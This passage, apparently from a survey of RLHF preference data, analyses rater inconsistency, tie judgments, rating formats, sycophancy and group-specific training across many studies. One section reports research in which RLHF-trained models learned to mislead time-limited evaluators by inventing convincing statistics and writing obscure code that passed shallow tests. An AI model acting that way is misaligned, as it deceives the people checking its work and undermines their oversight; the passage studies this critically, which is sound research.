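Nobody showed the same raters the same pairs again, which is the larger gap in the evidence. When raters disagree over length, some may always want short answers and others long ones, or hesitant raters may just be using length to decide. Zhang and colleagues describe most of these disagreements as individual predilections, which is plausible for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. For the rest, we can't tell from their data whether raters would make the same choice a week later.

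### Raters who see no difference

Much of the disagreement between raters is about whether one answer is better at all, not which one. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of raters at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. One group was made up of highly educated employees with several rounds of training in the work, and the other was hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could rate the two answers as equally good.

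The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other had a preference. For comparisons with a stated preference, Yan and colleagues report that the groups agreed on 77% and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so they presumably still include pairs that one group called a tie.

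Training therefore rarely reversed a verdict, at least for this company and these subjects. Many of the questions had correct answers, and the results would probably have been different for poems or political advice. Still, a developer who forced both groups to pick a winner would have recorded considerably more open disagreement, much of it on pairs where one group had no preference.

People may also find several answers acceptable without considering them equal. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or unacceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. Their motivating example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when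 Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer, almost exactly the share the study found. Chua and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that one winning answer hides legitimate cultural perspectives, but the study could not test whether acceptance varied by culture because it assigned prompts to people regardless of their background. The study does show that people are often content with more than one answer. When a labeling task allows only one winner, two raters who would both have been satisfied with either answer can end up choosing different ones.

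### One rater, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels reflect no settled preference, and they tested this on two datasets in which the same person had scored similar things more than once. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because these ratings concern requests rather than answers, they are related to preference labels but not the same.

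Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

Both overall inconsistency rates count some scores that look sensible. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and raters are supposed to score different answers differently. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one, for instance, both prompts were requests about cruelty to a cat, but one asked for more graphic detail. In about 106 of the 240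 observations counted as inconsistent, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

The 19.9% PRISM rate is also doubtful because the paper's appendix reports a rate of 55% (24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933) using the same thresholds for similarity and score differences. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning are a better test. On these pairs, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

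Raters scored the version about alarms 15 points higher on average, so some of them may have seen a real difference between the two. A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app is stronger evidence of unstable judgments. The average scores for the two wordings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points from one wording to the other, some up and some down.

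### What the 44 exact repeats contain

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the rater, prompt, answer and model were all the same. They sorted these pairs by what they thought had caused the inconsistency.

| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
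| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the answer or the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's words, scored 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

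Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of inconsistent repeats, not of labels in general, as they acknowledge. The sorting also depends on their view of what people could plausibly have preferences about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They may well be right, but labels on greetings have little bearing on whether a chatbot should praise a weak application letter. Another 18 cases involved matters of opinion, contested values or writing tasks, and they classed none of these as non-attitudes.

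PRISM's scores may also vary because participants rated answers side by side. They scored up to four answers in the opening turn and two answers from a single model in each later turn. An adequate answer may get a higher score next to a poor one than next to an excellent one. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers so that scores from one conversation would not serve as anchors in the next, but participants could still compare the answers in front of them. If someone uses the slider mainly to rank those answers, their scores can change from screen to screen while their underlying preference stays the same.

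Since both later answers came from the same model, they could also be word-for-word copies. This seems the most likely explanation for some of the repeated answers because they are so specific. One refers to earlier tips about investing, and another gives cookbook advice to someone who had asked for a story about chicken and dumplings. A chatbot would rarely produce such text twice in separate conversations, so the two copies probably appeared on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases by matching text, not by any gap in time, although they describe the scores as coming from different occasions.

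In four of the nine printed PRISM examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, close to the middle of the slider. A participant who saw two identical answers may have moved one slider and left the other alone. The rating would still be a poor measurement, but the rater would have taken a shortcut rather than changed their mind.

### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by comparing the variance of each rater's scores on a theme, such as privacy, with the variance of random groups of the same rater's scores, rather than by repeating items. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme were as scattered as their scores in general. Most raters had ratios below 1, which is some evidence that they had real views.

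This measure can count careful judgment as inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives a high score to every request that mentions self-harm, while another scores questions about prevention lower than requests for methods. The second rater's scores will be more scattered, so that rater will count as less consistent. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see that gap as proof that inconsistency is biased toward leniency, but it may be partly because people who judge each request on its details find more of them harmless.

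To count the flipped verdicts, they simulated panels of five raters, with a majority deciding whether each prompt scored above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.7% seems to combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, the better estimate for removing inconsistent raters is 11%, and that requires removing half of the raters, not just a few unreliable people.

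Li and colleagues also aimed for 64% of the requests in PluriHarms to be borderline, falling in the middle of the harm scale. A small shift in scores can change the verdict on these requests, but would matter much less in a dataset of clear cases.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks and judge clear items consistently are still inconsistent elsewhere, but their paper doesn't analyze attention checks. They also reply that inconsistency depends on wording and content, and they give evidence for this. Only 5% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% between the reactor requests. The paper's measure of scatter also varied more between themes than between people, and raters did not divide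 into careful and careless groups.

These results make it unlikely that a few bad raters caused the problem. They don't rule out inattention, because ordinary people skim too. People who skim will still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, but they may interpret two technical paragraphs about reactor controls very differently.

### Asking again after three days and after two years

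An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids several of these difficulties. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. The participants were judging for themselves and knew their own circumstances. An AI model had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially.

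Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The 24 inconsistent comparisons included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. For comparison, a person who picks her favorite 80% of the time on each occasion, and never calls a tie, would repeat her choice 68% of the time.

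Strong preferences seemed to last better than slight ones. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that had favored one answer. If slight preferences really are this unstable, more than half of those 673 judgments were weak evidence of what the same person would want three days later.

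People can contradict themselves within minutes, too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 returned. In each trial, they talked with four models in parallel, then scored each conversation and ranked all four. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The scores and rankings put pairs of models in the same order about 79% of the time, excluding ties.

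The same people's general views were much steadier. When they saw the description of good chatbot behavior they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test, because most people tend to stand by their own words. Almost half of them also edited the text when they had the chance, although the edits were mostly small. Still, it seems that people can know quite well what they want from an assistant in general and be much less sure which of two answers provides it.

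### Telling error, difference and indifference apart

A label is clearly an error when it conflicts with the rater's own standard. For example, if a user asks when the world will end and the answer just repeats the question, a good score is an error, because nobody asking that wants such an answer. It is also an error when a rater overlooks a false statement that would have changed her mind. In the PluriHarms pairs where one request was meant to be worse, 8% of scores clearly put the two in the wrong order, and many of those are probably errors too. Better instructions, more time and additional raters all help with such errors. However, false or broken content contributed to only 24% of disagreements in the HelpSteer2 sample and 14% in MultiPref, so correcting errors would leave most of the disagreement.

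Pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, especially over length, format and refusals, are the most likely to reflect real differences between people. PluriHarms offers some direct evidence of this. People who had experienced more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education rated them as less harmful. These effects were small. Li and colleagues found that the raters' recorded traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when they included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for the content of the requests. A questionnaire misses most of what makes people different, but these results give little support to the idea that a few demographic groups account for most disagreement.

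Indifference is the most likely explanation where raters call ties, accept several answers, or report slight preferences that don't recur. If a rater must choose between two equally good greetings, her label reflects no preference, however careful she is and whatever she values. Constructed preferences fall between indifference and difference. The rater who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 may care about both balance and candor, and have weighed them differently each time. Such a label contains some information about her values, but less than a firm choice would.

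It is still unknown how much of the disagreement between raters comes from error or indifference and how much from lasting differences between people, because none of these studies reports both self-consistency and agreement between raters for the same comparisons of answers. Comparing the 68% from one experiment with the 73% from another would be misleading, since the people, questions and answers were all different. A developer could find out by having several raters judge the same pairs twice, some days apart. The more often raters agreed with themselves than with each other, the more of their disagreement would reflect lasting differences.

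## How the labelling setting changes what raters prefer

Some of the variation in labels comes from how the task is set up. Developers decide whether raters score answers or compare them, how much time raters get, what they know about the system and which answers they see. Any of these choices can shift many labels in the same direction.

### Scoring answers one at a time or side by side

Suppose a rater scores answer A, which praises the job application letter, without seeing answer B. A doesn't mention that the letter's opening paragraph would suit any employer, and she doesn't notice this herself, so she gives A 4 out of 5. If she also sees B, which points out the problem, she will almost certainly notice that A left it out. But comparing the answers can also draw her attention to something trivial, such as B's untidy bullet points. She could therefore prefer different answers in the two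 formats.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 computer science graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two students judged each pair. On one occasion they scored each answer from 1 to 5, and on another they picked the better answer or said neither was better.

Side-by-side choices were little more reliable than scores in this study, although developers usually collect them partly because they expect them to be more reliable. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs when they compared answers directly (kappa 0.40), and on 54% when the researchers inferred the choice from their scores (kappa 0.38). A student's own judgments in the two formats matched on 60% of pairs and favoured opposite answers on 12%. On the remaining 28%, the student saw a difference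 in one format but not in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They could be right, but no students were given the same format twice, so ordinary inconsistency may explain much of the mismatch. In the ChatGPT-history experiment, people repeated their preference only 68% of the time even when the format stayed the same. Inconsistency may also explain why students strongly disagreed about different items in each format, with an overlap of 25% compared with roughly 11% expected by chance. If strong disagreements are often slips, they would not recur in the same format either.

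*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a larger conflict in an earlier experiment. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs. Across 500 pairs, the preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice about 60% of the time. The two formats favoured opposite answers in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

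The 60% disagreement is mostly not an effect of format, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues report that one person's direct choice matched the verdict of three others in the same format 62.7% of the time, with half a point for cases where only one side called a tie. By the same scoring rule, the two formats matched each other 63.1% of the time. Verdicts pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's choice, so format may still have had a modest effect.

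The raters' explanations don't suggest a simple rule. In one case, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored each answer separately marked the denser one down for straying from the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters tend to favor dense answers when scoring them separately.

Format had a clearer effect on which model seemed best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices between answers, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. In side-by-side comparisons, the picks based on choices won 45.1% of the time and those based on scores 39.2%. When people scored the answers separately, this difference disappeared, and both methods improved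 on unselected Alpaca answers by 4 or 5 points. A developer who collects labels and tests the result in the same format may therefore see an improvement that hardly shows up in another.

### What raters can check in the time they have

A false statement lowers an answer's rating only if the rater notices it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how an answer's tone affects what raters notice. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers themselves checked about 300 of them.

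| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because similar workers in a companion experiment gave planted answers to the wrong question the lower rating more than 97% of the time. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

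The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures are also based on around 60 answers per style, so 24.6% is about 14 answers. The researchers also knew which hypothesis they were testing. These weaknesses make the ranking in the right-hand column uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 25%.

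Raters may also give little weight to the errors they do see. When another group scored overall quality, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreported details from the request lowered it much less. More assertive answers got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise the scores, or good answers could seem more confident.

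What raters look for depends partly on what the developer mentions. When people checked an answer against a list of errors before scoring it, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who saw no list. Part of this difference arises because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. Still, if a developer wants accuracy to count, it makes sense to ask about it first.

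The evidence on whether raters prefer longer answers is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that they did, until repetition became a problem. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. But those answers came from Alpaca and were limited to about 100 words, so raters never compared a paragraph-long answer with a page-long one. A developer who measures length bias on short answers may miss it.

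### When training exploits what raters miss

The errors that raters miss become more serious once a model is trained on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work before and after such training. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

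The researchers used three rewards in training. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how these students checked code.

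| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the model's accuracy. Evaluators in the first row gave wrong verdicts more often than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

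The trained reading model still made up evidence, but more convincingly than before. In one case it invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so students relied on a few simple tests, and faulty programs often passed them all. This happened even though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

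Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the problem more time would solve. More time would probably solve a large part of it in the reading task, where the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The answer key came from people who had read without a time limit. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

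Both models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Current assistants would probably get most of these questions right, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often assistants mislead people today. The same difficulty remains whenever raters don't have enough time to check a model's work. The programming result is also better evidence about rewards based on superficial tests than about preference labels, because it used no human labels.

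### Agreement with the user

Raters find it harder to notice a false claim when they already believe it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and closeness to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

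Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the label, though not always the best. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. In a separate test, people tended to prefer an answer that corrected a user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it, but not reliably. As Wen and colleagues note, the researchers had told a model to make those false answers deceptive, so the test shows more about what can fool people than about what ordinarily does.

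Users are often right, and an answer that agrees with them is then correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where they reexamined Anthropic's labels alongside votes from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta with paid raters in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The grader matched, in 92% of test cases, the majority human verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate.

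| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This description fits Anthropic's data and Community Alignment reasonably well, but not Chatbot Arena. There, the preference was stronger for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, than for valid factual ones. It also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in Anthropic's data it fell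 from 12.5 to 2.9. If the Arena pattern is general, people who vote on answers to their own questions reward agreement most when the stakes are highest.

Even a weak preference can matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. In the earlier calculation, a similar margin of 58–42 could turn occasional praise for weak letters into the usual reply. The comparison is rough because the 59% includes cases where the user was right and cases where the agreeable answer was better in other ways. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe, a reward model trained on many valid user claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

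One suggestion is that the datasets differ partly because the raters had different roles. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user, Arena voters were real users, and Community Alignment's raters may have approached the task with values in mind. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their topics, their models and how those models produced the answers. Testing whether the roles matter would require showing the same pairs of answers to raters in different roles.

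### What raters believe the system can do

Raters' choices may also depend on how capable they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car to steer well prefers the video of it on the cliff road. If the car steers worse than she assumed, training on her label teaches it to take a road it can't drive safely.

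In a simple version of the argument, a successful trip on the risky road is worth 1, a crash −1 and the safe road 0. A rater who expects the car to succeed nine times in ten values the risky road at 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and prefers it. If the trained car succeeds only four times in ten, the risky road is worth −0.2, and she should have preferred the safe one. The opposite mistake also does harm, since a rater who underestimates a car that drives well teaches it to be needlessly slow.

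Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real choices by showing one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then judged the same kinds of video pairs, in which the car drove legally but either saved time or left more room for error. After attention checks, each group had 46 people.

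Participants who had seen an introductory video of a crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen one of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis included only choices that participants made with extremely high confidence. So the experiment offers some evidence that beliefs about a system can change labels, but it doesn't establish which driving style raters prefer when nobody has influenced them.

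Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences on a small grid with cliffs, where the trained agent sometimes moved at random. Training usually worked best when the simulated rater assumed the agent's true rate of random moves. The one exception was at a rate of 10%, where labels from a rater who assumed no random moves produced better results than labels from a rater who assumed the correct rate.

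A similar problem could arise with chat answers, which none of these experiments involved. A rater may prefer legal advice with precise case citations because she assumes the assistant can look them up. A model trained on that preference may learn to supply citations whether or not it can get them right. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its recent behavior as training goes on.

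### When all the answers are alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Community Alignment, compared the range of people's preferences with the range of answers models give. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each.

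The researchers had prepared three of those answers to express different values. In most cases, two answers contrasted secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security, and the third was a balance between them. The fourth was a default answer from a Llama model. The researchers scored people's choices from 0 to 1 on each dimension, leaving out choices of the default answer. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had an AI judge score the replies.

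People's averages spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, almost all the models' averages fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and security-minded answers.

Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance. People who picked at random among the three prepared answers would average about 0.5 overall, but with around seven requests per dimension, each person's average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.15. Since people often have no firm preference between answers, the 41% may overstate the mismatch. The similarity of the models' answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

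That similarity limits what labels can reveal. One of the paper's examples is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Let s be 1 for a reply that offers religious comfort and 0 for one that doesn't, let w be how much a rater values such comfort, and let q stand for everything else about the reply. If the rater's score for a reply is w × s + q, then

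r(A) − r(B) = w × (s(A) − s(B)) + q(A) − q(B)

If both replies are secular, s is 0 for both, so w drops out of the difference between their scores, which is all the Bradley–Terry formula uses. A devout rater and an atheist may then choose the same reply, perhaps for its warmer wording, and any value of w fits their labels equally well. Collecting more labels on secular replies would measure people's taste in wording more precisely but would provide no information about w.

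Developers usually generate candidate replies independently. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this, only 15% of four-answer sets, on average across models, included at least one answer that leaned traditional. That is roughly the rate expected if each answer had a 4% chance of leaning that way (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). At that rate, only about 8% of pairs would contain one answer of each kind, and the other 92% could not show which kind a rater prefers. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same secular reply in many ways.

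The remedy is to make the answers in a set depend on one another. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model to write all four answers at once and to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. When a set contains both a religious and a secular reply, s(A) − s(B) is nonzero for at least one pair, so the devout rater and the atheist can give different labels.

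The researchers tested whether this difference affects trained models. They took requests from the PRISM dataset and had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a given value, such as traditionalism. Training on independently generated answers barely moved the models toward that value, even when the answers came from the 21 models in PRISM. With negatively correlated answers, the trained models beat the originals on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Since one judge applied a fixed criterion, disagreement among raters can't explain why training on independently generated answers had so little effect. But people's labels are less consistent than this judge's, so a developer would need more of them to learn the same preference.

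Community Alignment uses this method to collect labels. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten raters judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how raters disagree about a single prompt. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

A wider choice of answers can still lead to a poor result if the developer fits one score to everyone's labels. This method also deliberately correlates the answers in each comparison, the case in which Gölz and colleagues found no limit to RLHF's worst-case loss. Such labels may be more useful for training assistants that adapt to different users and can give the devout user and the atheist different replies.

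## Experiments that change the raters and retrain the model

A devout rater and an atheist may give different labels, but that matters to users only if the difference also shows up in the trained model. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on labels from different people and comparing the results. Few have done so, partly because few public datasets record who gave each label. The existing experiments suggest that changing the raters changes the model somewhat, but they rarely separate the effect of the raters' group from chance differences between the individuals who took part.

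### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five answers to requests about gender, rating each answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 answers came from a small uncensored model. The researchers had told the model to write some of them as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality, so the answers probably differed far more than two drafts from a current assistant would.

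Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if half of women call an answer toxic (odds of 1 to 1), 45% of men do (odds of 0.82 to 1).

The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each group's ratings. Each comparison between two groups used the same number of ratings from both. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked whether each answer was emotionally aware.

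| Contrast | Difference in odds of a higher rating | The same difference, if half of the comparison group agrees | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women, toxicity | 18% lower | 45% against 50% | 0.035 lower toxicity with women's ratings |
| Conservatives compared with liberals, emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% against 50% | 0.049 higher awareness with liberals' ratings |
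| Black compared with White raters, emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% against 50% | 0.046 higher awareness with White raters' ratings |

Different units account for much of the contrast between 18% or 44% and the seemingly tiny differences between the trained models. In percentage points, gaps of up to 5 to 9 points between raters accompanied gaps of 3.5 to 5 points between models.

Comparing these gaps with the effect of training itself also shows how large they are. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised it by only 0.083, so replacing conservative raters with liberal ones made more than half as much difference as the training itself.

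Conservative and Black raters rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Higher ratings alone can't explain this, because DPO learns from comparisons between answers. If conservatives had added half a point to every rating, the same answer would have won each comparison. The groups must have ordered some answers differently or rated different answers.

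The second explanation is a real possibility. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings for emotional awareness, on answers from a pool of 1,761. If these ratings and an equal number from White participants were distributed among the answers at random, about two thirds of the White participants' ratings would be for answers that no Black participant had rated. The two models would then have learned from mostly different answers as well as from different people.

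Using seven models doesn't solve this problem, since all seven learned from the same ratings. It does average out random variation between training runs. On a general-knowledge test unrelated to the feedback, the gap between the liberal and conservative versions of a single model reached nearly 3 points in either direction, but averaged close to zero across the seven.

A better control would be to split the women at random into two halves and train a model on each half's labels. If those models also differed by 0.035, the gap between women and men would not be evidence of an effect of gender. None of the paper's four experiments includes this comparison. *BA-DPO* (2026) avoids the ambiguity in another way, by planting biases of known size in the labels. The starting model signs its answers with names from each group equally often, so any later preference for one group's names must come from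 the labels.

GPT-4o-mini's scoring is a further weakness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, which is reassuring about obvious cases. But if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, the model trained on their feedback will get higher scores for that reason alone. The experiment can't show that one group's feedback makes a better assistant, though Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements. No one from any of the groups rated the trained models' answers.

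The subject matter probably also makes the differences larger. Men and women have the most reason to react differently to requests about gender, and the sex of the raters would probably matter less for a model trained to write recipes or application letters.

Ali and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that groups differ somewhat in how they rate the same kind of material, and weaker evidence that these differences carry over into trained models.

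### A reliable effect can be a small one

The difference between men's and women's toxicity ratings has a p-value of 0.002, which means that chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the groups did not differ. But a p-value depends on the number of ratings as well as the size of the gap. Men gave about 2,550 toxicity ratings and women about 2,750. If the ratings are independent, a gap between 50% and 45% is about 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. With 100 ratings from each group, the same gap would be 0.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

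A gap of this size, however reliable, is almost useless for predicting what an individual will say. Suppose someone has to guess whether each rater in a group with equal numbers of men and women will call an answer toxic. Guessing "not toxic" every time is right for 55% of the men and 50% of the women, or 52.5% overall. Knowing each rater's sex doesn't improve the guesses, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for a man and either guess is equally good for a woman.

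Agreement within the groups was low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A developer who hired only women would still find a lot of disagreement among them.

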